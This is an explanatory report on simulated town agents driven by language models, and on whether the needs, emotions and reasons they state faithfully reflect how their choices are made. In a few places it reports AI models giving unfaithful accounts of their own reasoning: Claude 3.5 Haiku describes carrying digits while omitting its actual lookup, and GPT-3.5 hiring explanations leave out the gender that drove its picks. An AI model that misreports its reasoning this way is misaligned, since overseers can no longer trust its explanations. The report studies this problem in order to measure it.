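# Simulated agents with needs and emotions: do their stated reasons match how they decide?

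## What these simulated agents are and what a faithful explanation is

A simulated agent is a character in a computer-run world. Its words, and some or all of its choices, come from a language model, which is a program trained on text to produce more text one piece at a time. Researchers and game designers fill small simulated towns with these characters, who get up, cook breakfast, go to work and chat with the neighbours. Some designs also give each character an emotional state and needs such as food and rest, and have it write out its thoughts in plain language. These thoughts read like explanations of what the character does, but nobody can tell from the thoughts alone whether they are, because that depends on how the program works.

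When a character writes "I'm hungry" at noon and walks to the café, hunger is the reason only if something in the program represents hunger and affects the part that chose the café. A counterfactual test checks this by running the same situation again with one thing changed. If the character were full and everything else stayed the same, the trip should become less likely. The remark also shouldn't leave out a bigger cause. If the character's schedule already included lunch at the café at twelve, it might well have gone there even when full, and "I'm hungry" would just reflect what people usually write on the way to lunch.

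### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far and computes which tokens are likely to come next. The program draws one of them, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k)), where S(k) is the text after k steps, M is the model and ⊕ means "add to the end". Nothing else passes from one step to the next. The model's internal activity lasts for a single step, and the next step rebuilds whatever it needs from the text. (Working systems do keep a cache of earlier calculations, but only to save time: the model could recompute all of it from the tokens.)

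Levy and colleagues compare this to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds while they solve a problem on a whiteboard. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The board ends up holding what the person needed to carry on, but much of their thinking is never written down.

Separate requests to the model are just as disconnected. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as a function that takes a prompt, returns an answer and keeps nothing for the next call. The rest of an agent is ordinary code, which the paper calls the harness. It assembles each prompt, reads the answer and stores whatever should be kept for later calls. So what an agent "knows" about itself at a given moment can only be in the prompt or in the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which carry general knowledge such as when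 people usually eat lunch.

A simulation may keep a number for how full the hungry character is, but if the harness never puts it into the prompt, directly or in words, the number can't affect anything the model writes. The character's line about hunger would then come from the time of day and the model's general knowledge of lunch. Because the output also depends on a random draw, the same prompt may send the character to the café on one run and the library on the next. A cause of the choice is therefore something that changes the odds, and finding one takes repeated runs.

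### Generative Agents

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design that later daily-life simulations build on. In its simulated town, Smallville, gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then behind ChatGPT, writes for all 25 characters. Each character starts as a one-paragraph description. John Lin, for example, runs a pharmacy, loves his family and knows his neighbour Yuriko well. The harness splits the paragraph into separate memories and stores them in a memory stream, a dated list in plain English. It then adds whatever the character does, sees or hears to the list.

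The list soon grows too long for a prompt, so the harness picks from it. It scores every memory on recency, importance and relevance. Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the memory was last retrieved. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the memory is stored (cleaning a room gets a 2, asking a crush on a date an 8). Relevance is how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The harness rescales each score to between 0 and 1, adds the three together, and puts the memories with the highest totals into the prompt. A memory left out of the prompt has no influence on that request, even if it would have mattered a lot to a person.

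The harness prompts the model for reflections when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happens two or three times a game day. The model reads the 100 latest records, generates three questions about them, and draws conclusions from the memories relevant to each question. It also cites the numbered records that support each conclusion. For example, it concludes that Klaus Mueller, a student, is dedicated to his research "because of 1, 2, 8, 15". This citation is already a stated reason, and the harness stores the conclusion with pointers to those records. But the design includes no check of whether the conclusion would have changed if record 8 had been missing.

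Plans keep a character's day coherent. Park and colleagues found that without a plan, a character named Klaus would eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one, because each time they asked the model only what he should be doing at that hour. They therefore had the model first sketch the day in five to eight chunks, then break these into hours and the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. As the day goes on, the model receives what the character has just observed and outputs whether he should continue with the plan or react.

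Smallville does not simulate hunger. The server records each character's location, current action and the object it is using. If Klaus had said on the way to lunch that he was hungry, the remark could have been based only on his schedule, the clock and perhaps a memory of an earlier meal. *Humanoid Agents* (Wang, Chiu and Chiu, 2023) added needs and emotions to the design later that year.

### What the believability test measured

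Park and colleagues wanted characters that give an "illusion of life", a phrase from Disney animation, and they note that expressions like "the agent decides" are shorthand and don't imply genuine agency. To test for this illusion, they asked the agents 25 questions on topics such as themselves, their memories and their plans ("Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?"). Then 100 raters each watched a replay of one agent's life, with access to its whole memory stream, and ranked competing answers by believability.

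The competing answers came from the full design, three ablations (versions with parts removed), and crowdworkers who played the character. On a rating scale borrowed from multiplayer games, the full design scored 29.89, the version without reflection 26.88, and the version without reflection or planning 25.64. The crowdworkers scored 22.95 and the version with no access to the memory stream scored 21.21, a difference that was not statistically significant. The crowdworkers had no special skill at the task, so it would be generous to conclude that the agents were more believable than people.

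All the versions in this test answered from the memories of a single two-day run of the full design. The ablations therefore show what each part adds to interview answers, but nobody reran the simulation with that part removed. The raters judged how convincing each answer was. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that human judgement can test only how convincing an explanation is, because people who understood the model well enough to say whether its explanation was true would not need the explanation. A rater who can read the memory stream can see what might have gone into a prompt, but not which part of the prompt influenced the model.

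A wrong stated reason hardly matters in a game, but it does damage when agents are used to test social interventions, because it leads to wrong predictions once conditions change. Park hopes to use agents this way, for instance to see how an online forum would respond to a measure against disinformation, according to Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023). *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to social simulation generally, arguing that believable output is no evidence of how an agent reached it and that agents' reasons are typically put together after the fact. It is a position paper that relies on other people's experiments, many of which did not involve simulation.

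### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it names what actually caused the choice and leaves out no major cause. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a faithful explanation must also correctly describe how the causes relate to one another.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model used a kind of lookup for adding something near 36 to something near 60, alongside features that did ordinary addition. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, which is a plausible explanation but omits the lookup.

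*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can also get something wrong and still explain faithfully how it did so. Some Smallville characters walked into shops after closing time, and Park and colleagues suspect that the descriptions of the shops didn't convey the rule. If so, a faithful explanation would be that nothing in the prompt mentioned closing time, even though people wouldn't expect a shopper to give that reason.

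An explanation can be unfaithful by citing a reason that was not a cause, or by omitting one that was. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of omission from an experiment on hiring. They asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a line about character and skills. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited traits and skills, and often age, but never gender. They may also have cited skills that were not a cause. The younger candidate's skills were identical in both versions, yet that candidate's share fell from 74% to 30%. This doesn't prove that skills had no effect, which would take a separate test that changes only the skills.

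Matton and colleagues turn the idea into a measurement. For a question x and a factor C in it, such as gender, the causal effect is

CE(x, C) = the average, over the other values c′ that C could take, of D( P(answer | x with C = c′) ‖ P(answer | x) )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is zero if changing the factor leaves the answers as they were. Next to this they put the rate at which the model's explanations cite that factor as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across all the factors in the question. For the character in the café, the same recipe would mean changing its hunger, its schedule and the hour one at a time, over many runs, and comparing how much each change moves the choice with how often the character mentions it.

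Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), object that any explanation in words is a compression, and that a missing factor may make it incomplete rather than unfaithful. Barez and colleagues agree that an explanation needn't report every internal computation, but they ask for the critical causes. The disagreement is therefore partly about which causes are critical. For a simulated agent, a workable test is whether changing a factor alone would often have changed the choice. By that test, a character explaining why it went to the café may leave out the weather if it had little effect on the choice, but should mention the schedule that was sending it there anyway.

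Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fail somewhere, because it approximates the process it describes. Instead of a yes-or-no verdict, they call for degrees of faithfulness, judged for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Researchers also can't observe the process directly to check an explanation against it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that every test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and that verdicts can vary with the task and the model. Results from hiring questions or arithmetic may therefore not apply to a simulated town.

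### Before the choice, after it, or when somebody asks

A stated reason can influence the action it explains only if the model writes the reason first. If a character writes "I'm hungry" before "go to the café", those words are part of the text the model is continuing when it produces the action, so they can influence the choice. But the schedule may already have made the café nearly certain, so that the stated hunger has little effect. As a simple check, Barez and colleagues suggest replacing the statement with its negation and seeing whether the conclusion stays the same.

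Even words that influence the choice may explain little. Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that computes each term of a number sequence from the earlier ones: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program needs the earlier numbers to reach 42, but they don't explain how it computed 42. Stating the reason before the choice doesn't seem to make the reason more faithful by itself either. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) compared giving the reason before and after the answer on short tasks, such as spotting which of two sentences is nonsensical. It found that putting the reason first did not improve faithfulness, perhaps because the models could get the answer without reasoning in advance. An agent deciding to go to lunch at noon probably doesn't need to reason in advance either. Experiments on chain of thought, the reasoning that models write before an answer, use harder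 tasks.

If the order is reversed, the model writes "go to the café" first and then the reason. The words of the reason cannot have caused the choice, because the choice was written first, but they may still correctly name what did. For example, if the prompt described the character as very hungry, that description could have influenced both the choice and the reason. But the choice is now in the text too, and the model will tend to write a reason that suits it. If the random draw had landed on the library, the reason would most likely have been about books.

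An answer to a later question is even further removed from the original choice. It comes from a new call with a new prompt, which the harness fills with whatever memories it retrieves then, and the prompt behind the original choice may be gone. Eddy Lin, a music student in Smallville, plans a short walk during an afternoon hour meant to "recharge his creative energy". His father sees him walking and asks how his composition is going. Eddy replies that he has been taking walks "to clear my head and get some inspiration". The reply fits the plan, but the prompt that Park and colleagues print for it includes only Eddy's walking, his composition and some facts about his father, not the line about creative energy. The model could have composed a fitting reason from those details alone.

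The same doubt applies to the town's Valentine's party. Twelve characters heard about it but seven stayed away, and Park and colleagues interviewed those seven. Three cited conflicts, including Rajiv, a painter, who said he was too busy with an upcoming show. The other four said they were interested, though they had made no plan to go. The show may have been why the model left the party out when it wrote Rajiv's plan for the day. Or the invitation may have been missing from that prompt, and the show may just have been the best excuse in his memory when he was interviewed. His answer fits both explanations, but rerunning the planning step with the show deleted from his memories would help to tell them apart.

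## How needs are stored, put into words and used to change plans

Characters in Smallville could mention hunger, but the program did not store how hungry they were. Humanoid Agents, which Wang and colleagues built on the Smallville design in 2023, stores five needs for each character: fullness, fun, health, social contact and energy. Each need has a need value from 0 (not met at all) to 10 (fully met). The day begins at 6 am with energy at 10 and the other four at 5.

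Time passes in steps of 15 minutes until midnight. At each step the character carries out one activity from its plan, and any need that the activity meets goes up by one point. Each of the other needs has a set chance of dropping by a point. Over five hours, fullness and health fall by 1 point on average, social contact and fun by 4, and energy by 5. Wang and colleagues chose these rates so that the needs would have some influence on behaviour, given how often the characters' activities met each one. The rates don't come from human physiology.

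### From a low number to a new plan

The language model receives a character's needs as state descriptions instead of numbers. When the harness checks whether a character should change its plans, it ignores any need at 4 or above and turns each lower value into an adjective, usually with a modifier. A fullness of 3 becomes "slightly hungry", 2 "hungry", 1 "very hungry" and 0 "extremely hungry". The other needs use the same modifiers with "bored", "unwell", "lonely" and "tired".

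Suppose that John Lin, the pharmacist, has a fullness of 1 at 4 pm and no meal planned until dinner at 7.

1. The harness looks up the 1 and writes that John is very hungry.
2. It puts this into a prompt along with John's plan from 4 pm onwards. The prompt asks whether he should change the plan and, if so, how, in one sentence. The model might answer that he should have a snack while he carries on serving customers.
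3. A second prompt contains that sentence and the old plan, and the model writes a new plan with a snack at 4.
4. John has the snack. The harness asks the model whether this activity involves "eating food", yes or no. The model answers yes, and fullness goes up to 2.
5. At 4:15 the state description is "hungry", and the harness asks about the plan again.

Hunger no longer appears in the prompt once fullness reaches 4, which takes 45 minutes of eating. Fifteen minutes of eating adds the same amount to fullness whatever the food.

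A counterfactual test of whether hunger caused the snack could raise John's fullness to 5, which would remove the words "very hungry" from the first prompt. Raising it to 9 would have the same effect, because both values produce the same prompt. The second prompt contains only the suggestion and the old plan, so if the suggestion was just "have a snack at the counter", the model wrote the new plan from a prompt that didn't include the word "hungry".

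Because the threshold is 3, the prompt usually contains nothing about hunger at lunchtime on an ordinary day. A character who skips breakfast loses, on average, a little over one point of fullness between 6 am and noon, which leaves it just under 4, and even a short breakfast restores a point. A character who says "I'm hungry" on the way to the café is therefore in much the same position as one in Smallville.

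### Setting one need to zero

Wang and colleagues tested whether the needs influence behaviour by starting the day with one need at zero. They used eight characters: John and Eddy Lin, and six from the sitcoms *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. They compared how long each character spent on activities that meet that need with how long the character spent on them in a normal day.

| Need set to zero | Hours spent meeting it on a normal day (of 18) | Average change | Range across the eight characters |
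|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 2.75 | +156% | +53% to +240% |
| Energy | 5.75 | +56% | −39% to +153% |
| Fullness | 2.75 | +35% | −45% to +112% |
| Social contact | 8.75 | +12% | −15% to +34% |
| Fun | 11 | −9% | −26% to +12% |

The results are clearest for health, since all eight characters spent more time on it, typically by looking for medical help. The results for fullness are mixed. Sheldon Cooper more than doubled his eating time, Leonard Hofstadter and Penny didn't change theirs, and Rachel Greene, who began the day "extremely hungry", spent 45% less time eating than usual. The comparison uses one simulated day, and the model's output varies from run to run, so a single character's figure may be mostly chance.

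Wang and colleagues point out that the three needs with the largest effects are at the bottom of the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, among the needs that people have to meet before they turn to others. That may read too much into the ranking, because the characters already spent 11 of their 18 waking hours on things they enjoyed. Even a day of nothing but fun would have been an increase of only 64%, so the effect for fun could not have been as large as the one for health.

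Boredom also lasted for only a small part of the 11 hours. Wang and colleagues attribute the small effects on fun and social contact to the characters meeting these needs early in the day and then moving on to other things, such as Penny's shifts at the Cheesecake Factory. If about six in ten activities add a point of fun, the value climbs from 0 to 4 in roughly two hours. After that, the prompt no longer describes the character as bored, but the count of enjoyable activities continues until midnight.

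So the −9% doesn't show whether "extremely bored" affects a character's next decision. Even the large figure for health is about total time. If a character in this simulation says it went to the cinema because it was bored, the experiment gives no reason to believe it. Wang and colleagues recorded what the characters did and didn't compare it with any reasons they gave. A better test would look only at the first change of plan, over many runs with and without the state description.

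### When the record is wrong

The harness uses the language model to keep the need values up to date. After every activity, it prompts the model with a yes-or-no question for each need, such as whether the activity involves "doing something enjoyable" or whether it improves the character's own physical health. Three volunteers answered the same questions about one day of John and Eddy Lin's activities, 144 in all, and Wang and colleagues compared the majority answers with the model's.

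The model and the volunteers agreed on 97% of activities for fullness and 86% for energy, but only 74% for social contact, 69% for health and 66% for fun. In nearly all the errors, the model counted an activity as meeting a need when the volunteers did not. It counted 49 activities (34%) as good for the character's health, while the volunteers counted 7 (4.9%). For fun, the figures were 44.4% for the model and 10.4% for the volunteers, and for social contact they were 47.2% and 24.3%. When John, who works in a pharmacy, handed medicine to other people, the model often counted this as looking after his own health. It also counted checking the stock as social and getting feedback from a professor as enjoyable.

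These errors are large enough to change what goes into the prompt. By the model's count, about 9 of the 20 activities in five hours would add a point of fun, while decay removes at most 4 points, so the value rises towards its ceiling. By the volunteers' count, only about 2 would add a point, so the value would fall until the prompt described the character as bored. The experiment with needs set to zero probably used the same questions to sort activities, in which case its 11 hours of enjoyment include a good deal of ordinary work mislabelled in the same way.

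Suppose Eddy has a tedious day of coursework, but the model records it as fun. His prompt therefore doesn't mention boredom, and he stays at his desk all evening. When asked why he didn't go out, he says he wasn't bored. This explanation may be faithful, because his fun value was high and a low one might well have sent him out. Eddy reasoned correctly from a false record of his own state, so anyone who looked only at the prompt and his choice would find nothing wrong. The volunteers found this kind of mistake by going back to the activities themselves.

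All of these results are from 2023, and the characters ran on GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues expected models with more common sense to make fewer errors like the one about the pharmacist. They were very likely right, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current models. But the threshold and the wording rule are ordinary code, so a better model would still receive the same phrases.

The system passes emotion to the model through the same question about the plan. Each character has one of seven emotions, normally "neutral", and any emotion other than neutral triggers the question. Emotions faded so fast that a character who woke up sad could be neutral after washing, so Wang and colleagues measured each emotion's effect by holding it constant for a whole day. Anger added an average of 15 activities that expressed it, sadness and fear 10 each, disgust 4 and surprise 1. Happiness reduced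 the number of activities that expressed it by 3, though the accompanying text gives 2. An emotion held all day is an unusually strong influence, so these numbers don't show how much a passing mood matters. Newer systems such as *Sentipolis* (2026) concentrate on emotion.

The harness also keeps a closeness score for each pair of characters and adds or subtracts a point after each conversation, depending on whether the character enjoyed it. Conversations were longest at medium closeness. Among the *Friends* characters, they averaged 6.8 turns between distant pairs, 8.2 between close pairs and 7.2 between very close pairs. Each average comes from only the first five conversations, so the pattern is tentative.

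### Needs in AgentSociety

Later designs handle more of this in code. *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated city with more than 10,000 characters, whose needs follow Maslow's hierarchy from food and rest up to safety and company. The harness stores each character's current needs and how satisfied they are in a list of labelled entries, alongside others such as the character's finances. The needs change with what the character does, what happens to it and its current psychological state. The most pressing need then leads to a plan, and the plan to a sequence of actions.

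For a hungry character, the need leads to an intention to eat, the intention to a type of place, and the character's age and stamina, the weather and the traffic to a distance it is willing to travel. A formula then picks the restaurant:

P(j) = (S_j / D_j^β) / Σ_k (S_k / D_k^β)

Here P(j) is the chance of choosing place j, S_j is how attractive the place is, D_j is how far away it is, and β sets how strongly distance deters the character. The sum runs over all candidate places. If two restaurants are equally attractive, one 500 metres away and the other a kilometre, and β is 2, the character goes to the nearer one 80% of the time.

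Hunger can therefore be the real reason the character went to a restaurant but have no effect on which restaurant it chose. If the character says it chose the place because it felt like noodles, the explanation is plausible but false, since the formula has no term for what the character feels like eating. Piao and colleagues use a formula here partly because it needs fewer calls to the language model and partly because its choices fit the way people move around a city.

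A closely related design gives the arithmetic for the needs themselves. Yan, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design*, measure how strong a need is, so hunger goes up over time and a meal brings it down:

N_t = min( N_max, N_(t−1) + Inc_t − ΔN_(t−1) )

N_t is the current need, N_(t−1) the need one step earlier, Inc_t its natural increase, and ΔN_(t−1) the amount the last action satisfied. N_max is the need's maximum. If hunger is at 6, rises by 1, and a meal reduces it by 4, it falls to 3. Hunger and tiredness follow this rule because they develop in much the same way whatever a person thinks about them.

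Safety and social belonging depend more on how a person sees things, so Yan and colleagues have the language model judge how events affect these needs. The model is given the character's profile, current state and past experiences, along with a description of the event. It reasons in writing, then decides how far the event changes the need, so a written reason can come before the need value and help to cause it. Suppose a friend doesn't answer a message. The model writes that the character feels left out and raises its need for company, and the character goes to a party that evening. "I was lonely" might be a faithful explanation for going. But the loneliness came from how the model interpreted the unanswered message, and on another run it might have written that the friend was probably busy.

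In ablation tests, Yan and colleagues also removed the modules for motivation (which contains the needs), planning and learning one at a time, and compared the characters' movements with those of 159 people in Beijing over a week. Each removal multiplied the errors by between 1.5 and 3.2. This is good evidence that the modules affect behaviour, and better evidence than a believability rating, because it uses real journeys. It doesn't test the reason for any particular journey, since a character could move like a resident of Beijing and still give the wrong reason for every trip. AgentSociety's documentation now recommends a second version of the platform for new projects.

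### Needs that the world enforces

In Humanoid Agents, a character can spend a whole day at a fullness of 0 without fainting or even walking more slowly. Its prompts include the words "extremely hungry", but if those words don't change what the model writes, hunger has no effect. This need is only described, whereas an enforced need also has consequences in the code, whatever the model writes.

Money in AgentSociety is partly outside the language model's control. Characters earn wages to pay for what they consume, and a separate economic simulator keeps the accounts (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025, *A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents with Realistic Environments*). If the model writes that a character is rich, the character's balance doesn't change. Piao and colleagues justify such limits more generally by arguing that a simulation that relies on the model alone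 will drift away from reality, because models make things up.

Two simulations from 2026 enforce the characters' need for energy. In *TerraLingua* (2026), characters live on a grid where they gather food, exchange energy, reproduce and write texts that others can read and change. Resources and lifespans are limited, unlike in what the paper calls the "consequence-free" worlds of earlier simulations. The texts outlive their writers, and over the runs the characters developed a division of labour and made attempts at government. An "AI Anthropologist", a system of language models, reads the logs and interprets them without intervening. Its explanations of why the characters did something may also be plausible without being faithful, but whether a character still has energy doesn't depend on anybody's interpretation.

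The rules are easier to follow in *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), which simulates a survival economy rather than daily life. It has five agents, each run by a different small language model, and lasts 30 simulated days. Each day an agent can attempt a job, donate energy to another agent, or do nothing. The jobs are exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, depending on difficulty. An agent whose energy reaches zero stops running, and only a donation can bring it back.

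What uses up the energy is writing. Each call to the model costs

C = k · T · S^α

where T is the number of tokens the model produces, including its reasoning, S is the size of the model, k is 0.015 and α is normally 0.5. The smallest models have a size of 4, so they pay 0.03 per token, and the largest, with a size of 9, pays 0.045. An inner monologue of 10,000 tokens would cost 300 units in one case and 450 in the other. A long passage about the need to save energy makes the problem worse, which is not true of a character in Humanoid Agents who writes about being tired.

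Hansen and colleagues ran the simulation with two instructions. When they told each agent to maximise its own energy, the three smaller agents lasted all 30 days in every run. The two larger ones shut down every time, after an average of 14 and 5 days of activity, and no agent donated anything to revive them. When they told the agents to maximise the whole group's energy, the agents donated. One of the small agents spent 29% of its actions on donations, almost all the donations went to the two large agents, and the small agent shut down in two of the five runs.

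Then Hansen and colleagues set α to zero, so that every model paid the same price per token. No agent shut down under either instruction, and the donations stopped. Together these results come close to a counterfactual test of why the agents donated, since they did so only when they had the group instruction and some agents were shutting down. An agent that explained a donation by saying its neighbour had run out of energy would be naming a real cause but omitting an equally important one, the sentence in its prompt about the group's total. However, setting α to zero also cut the price per token by at least half for everyone, so the agents were richer as well as less likely to shut down.

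Counting tokens in code prevents the kind of error that Wang and colleagues found, in which an agent got energy back because a model mistook stock-taking for a rest. But it doesn't guarantee that the need influences the agent's choices. The prompts gave survival as the main goal and listed the cost per token, yet the two larger agents ran out of energy in every run under the normal prices. They produced more tokens than the others even when all tokens cost the same. The energy accounts alone show exactly why they shut down. But if one of them had picked an easy job and explained that it was low on energy, the accounts could confirm only that its energy was low. Finding out whether that was why it picked the job would require rerunning the same day with more energy in reserve.

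## How an agent chooses between activities

An agent may say it took an easy job because its energy was low. Whether that was the reason depends on how the choice was made, and simulations use three main designs. In some, ordinary code scores the options and picks one, and a language model only puts the result into words. In others, the model generates a few activities and a separate step picks one. In the simplest, a single request to the model produces the activity, often with a reason.

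This report calls whatever writes the agent's reason the narrator. The narrator's only record of the choice is what its prompt contains, and the designs differ in how much information about the choice the prompt includes.

| What picks the activity | Where the cause lies | What the narrator has access to |
|---|---|---|
| A scoring rule in code | In the scores | Only the scores that the harness puts into its prompt |
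| A separate step, from the model's suggestions | Partly in what the model suggested, partly in the step that picked | Whatever the harness passes on from each step |
| The model, in a single request | In how the model processed the prompt | The whole prompt, but no record of how much each part counted |

### Scores in The Sims

The Sims, a computer game from 2000, has no language model, so it shows how agents can choose by a rule alone. Its characters, called Sims, live in a house and either follow the player's orders or look after themselves. *Jefferson Spectrum of Challenge*, a design page from the game's developer, Maxis, says that each Sim's mental and physical needs determine its overall happiness.

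The objects around the house store the information about how to meet those needs. *Some notes on programming objects in The Sims* (Forbus and Wright, 2001), co-written by the game's designer, Will Wright, explains the system. Each object has a list of activities a Sim can do with it. Each activity has a check on whether it is currently possible, a procedure to run if a Sim chooses it, and "advertisements", which are numbers for the needs it will meet. A toilet, for example, advertises up to 70 points for the bladder need. A Sim without orders considers every possible activity of every object and chooses the one that maximises its current happiness.

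Personality and distance can both change an advertisement's strength. Feeding the fish in an aquarium offers between 1 and 11 points of fun, depending on how playful the Sim is. An object's designer can also make its advertisements fade with distance, quickly or slowly. Wright had been working on a simulation of ants that followed pheromone markers, and the Sims respond to objects in a similar way, according to PC Gamer's *Will Wright says the original Sims AI was actually too good*.

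In a simplified version of such a rule, an activity's score is the urgency of the need it meets, multiplied by the points it advertises and by the share of those points that remains at the agent's distance from it.

| Activity | Urgency of the need | Points advertised | Share left at this distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat from the fridge | Hunger, 0.5 | 60 | 1.0 | 30 |
| Chat with a neighbour in the garden | Company, 0.9 | 50 | 0.5 | 22.5 |
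| Watch television | Fun, 0.4 | 40 | 0.9 | 14.4 |

Hunger and distance both caused the Sim to go to the fridge. If the urgency of its hunger had been 0.2, the fridge would have scored 12 and the Sim would have gone to chat with the neighbour. If the neighbour had been standing in the kitchen, the chat would have scored 45 and the Sim would have chosen it. Each of these counterfactual tests takes one line of arithmetic, whereas testing a language model this way would take many runs.

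If a language model writes the Sim's thoughts and its prompt mentions only the trip to the fridge, it will probably write "I'm hungry", which is a good guess but leaves out the distance. Adding the needs to the prompt could make the explanation worse. Because the Sim is much lonelier than it is hungry, the model might write that it went to the kitchen hoping to find company. With the scores in the prompt, the model could correctly write that company was the more urgent need but the neighbour was too far away.

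Without the scores, the narrator can give a faithful explanation only by luck. Even if it has them, the explanation may not reflect them, because "I'm hungry" is still the most natural thing to write about opening a fridge. A designer who cares more about accuracy than style could use ordinary code to fill in a sentence from the top two scores.

Forbus and Wright's example of a new object, the Joy Booth, shows that a sensible reason for a choice can easily differ from its cause. The booth is a converted shower that improves a Sim's mood and meets its needs for fun and company. Its designer sets the advertised numbers separately from the actual effects, which are set in the procedure that runs when a Sim uses the booth. Sims used it so often that they neglected their friends and lost sleep, and in early versions they kept using it until they collapsed.

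A Sim's choice of activity depends on the advertised number. The actual effect matters only by changing the Sim's needs before the next choice. A Sim in the queue for the booth might explain that the booth always cheers it up, but it would still choose the booth if the booth advertised just as strongly and had no effect. It would probably come back even sooner, because its needs would still be unmet.

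In the original game, players work out the characters' reasons for themselves, with some help from the catalogue, which labels one oven "Hunger: 5" (Grand Text Auto, 2008). The developers had little need to show the whole calculation, since a plausible reason is enough to make a character seem intelligent. *Notes from Matt Brown's (EA/Maxis) invited talk at AIIDE 2006* records his view that players usually mistake complicated hidden computation for random behaviour, and that a game's characters need to seem intelligent rather than be intelligent.

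The restaurant formula in AgentSociety works in much the same way, so a narrator there would need the scores too.

### One request for everything

Smallville and Humanoid Agents do not score activities, so the agent does whatever activity the language model writes. When a character in Humanoid Agents is hungry, the system prompts the model to decide whether to change the character's plan, but no rule compares possible activities, such as having a snack or taking a nap.

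If the model writes the reason in the same request as the action, it has access to every word that could have influenced the choice, including the lunch schedule and the phrase "very hungry". In that respect, it has an advantage over a narrator for The Sims. But the program doesn't record how much the schedule and the hunger each influenced the choice, so nobody can give the model those scores. Researchers can only estimate them from outside, with counterfactual tests.

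### The steps in D2A

The Desire-driven Autonomous Agent (D2A) divides the choice into several requests. *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts a character called Alice in a house with a kitchen, living area, bedroom and bathroom. She has 11 desires, including hunger, social connectivity, joy, passion and spiritual satisfaction. The harness stores each as a value from 0 to 10.

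A higher value means the desire is better satisfied. For social connectivity, 0 means complete isolation and 10 means strong, supportive relationships. The name "hunger" is misleading, because that value also goes up when Alice eats. In an example from the paper, a light meal raises it to 8, and the model's answer calls it "satiety".

Alice also has an expected value for each desire, which depends on her personality. The harness describes her personality by pairing adjectives such as "sociable" with randomly chosen adverbs. Her expected value for social connectivity is 9 if she is extremely sociable and 7 if she is slightly sociable. Her current values start at random. At every step, each may fall by one point, with a probability that also depends on her personality.

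The harness then turns the current values into words. In the paper, the language model writes these state descriptions by answering preset questions. By default, the released code looks them up in a fixed table, where the description for a social connectivity value of 1 begins "Very lonely". With the table, the same value always produces the same words, so a change in the description must come from a change in the value. When the model writes the description, the wording can also vary from run to run.

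Choosing the activity takes three more stages.

1. The model receives the state descriptions, Alice's personality, her surroundings and what has happened so far. It proposes three activities, such as getting dressed, preparing a meal and meditating.
2. For each activity, the model imagines how Alice's desires would stand afterwards.
3. The model receives the activities and these forecasts, together with Alice's personality and surroundings, and picks one.

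After the activity, the same model responds to another request by describing what happened in the house, and the harness updates the desires.

Wang, Chen and colleagues measure how far Alice is from what she expects with a quantity they call dissatisfaction:

δ = Σ_d max(v*_d − v_d, 0)

Here v*_d is the expected value of desire d and v_d is its current value. The formula adds up the shortfalls and counts any desire above its expected value as zero.

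For example, Alice expects 8 for hunger and has 3, expects 9 for social connectivity and has 7, and expects 6 for joy and has 8. Her shortfalls are 5, 2 and 0, so her dissatisfaction across these three desires is 7. The 2 extra points of joy don't offset the shortfall in social connectivity. A meal that raised hunger to 7 would reduce her dissatisfaction to 3, while a chat that raised social connectivity to 9 would reduce it only to 5.

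A rule that minimised dissatisfaction would therefore pick the meal, but D2A has no such rule. Wang, Chen and colleagues use the formula to evaluate the agent, and they prompt the language model to choose the activity. If the model picks the chat because Alice's personality includes "extremely sociable", the program doesn't override that choice. The model might even pick the activity with the worst forecast.

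When Alice cooks, any stage may therefore be the cause. The meal may have had the best forecast of the three suggestions. Perhaps the other two suggestions were poor, and the model would have chosen a nap if it had proposed one. Or the model may have picked the meal for its own sake, without using the forecasts. If Alice says that she compared her options and eating would help most, a reader can confirm from the log that the options and forecasts existed, but not that the forecasts determined her choice.

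The separate stages make that easier to test, because each leaves a text that researchers can edit. They could swap the meal's forecast with the chat's, then repeat only the final request. If the model usually chose the chat instead, the forecasts would be one cause of its choice. If it kept picking the meal, Alice's explanation would be plausible but unfaithful.

### What D2A's results measure

Wang, Chen and colleagues compared D2A with three other agents. ReAct writes out reasoning before each action, LLMob draws motivations from the character's profile and uses them to generate likely activities, and BabyAGI works through a list of tasks in order of priority. All four ran on Llama 3.1 70B, but only D2A received descriptions of the desires.

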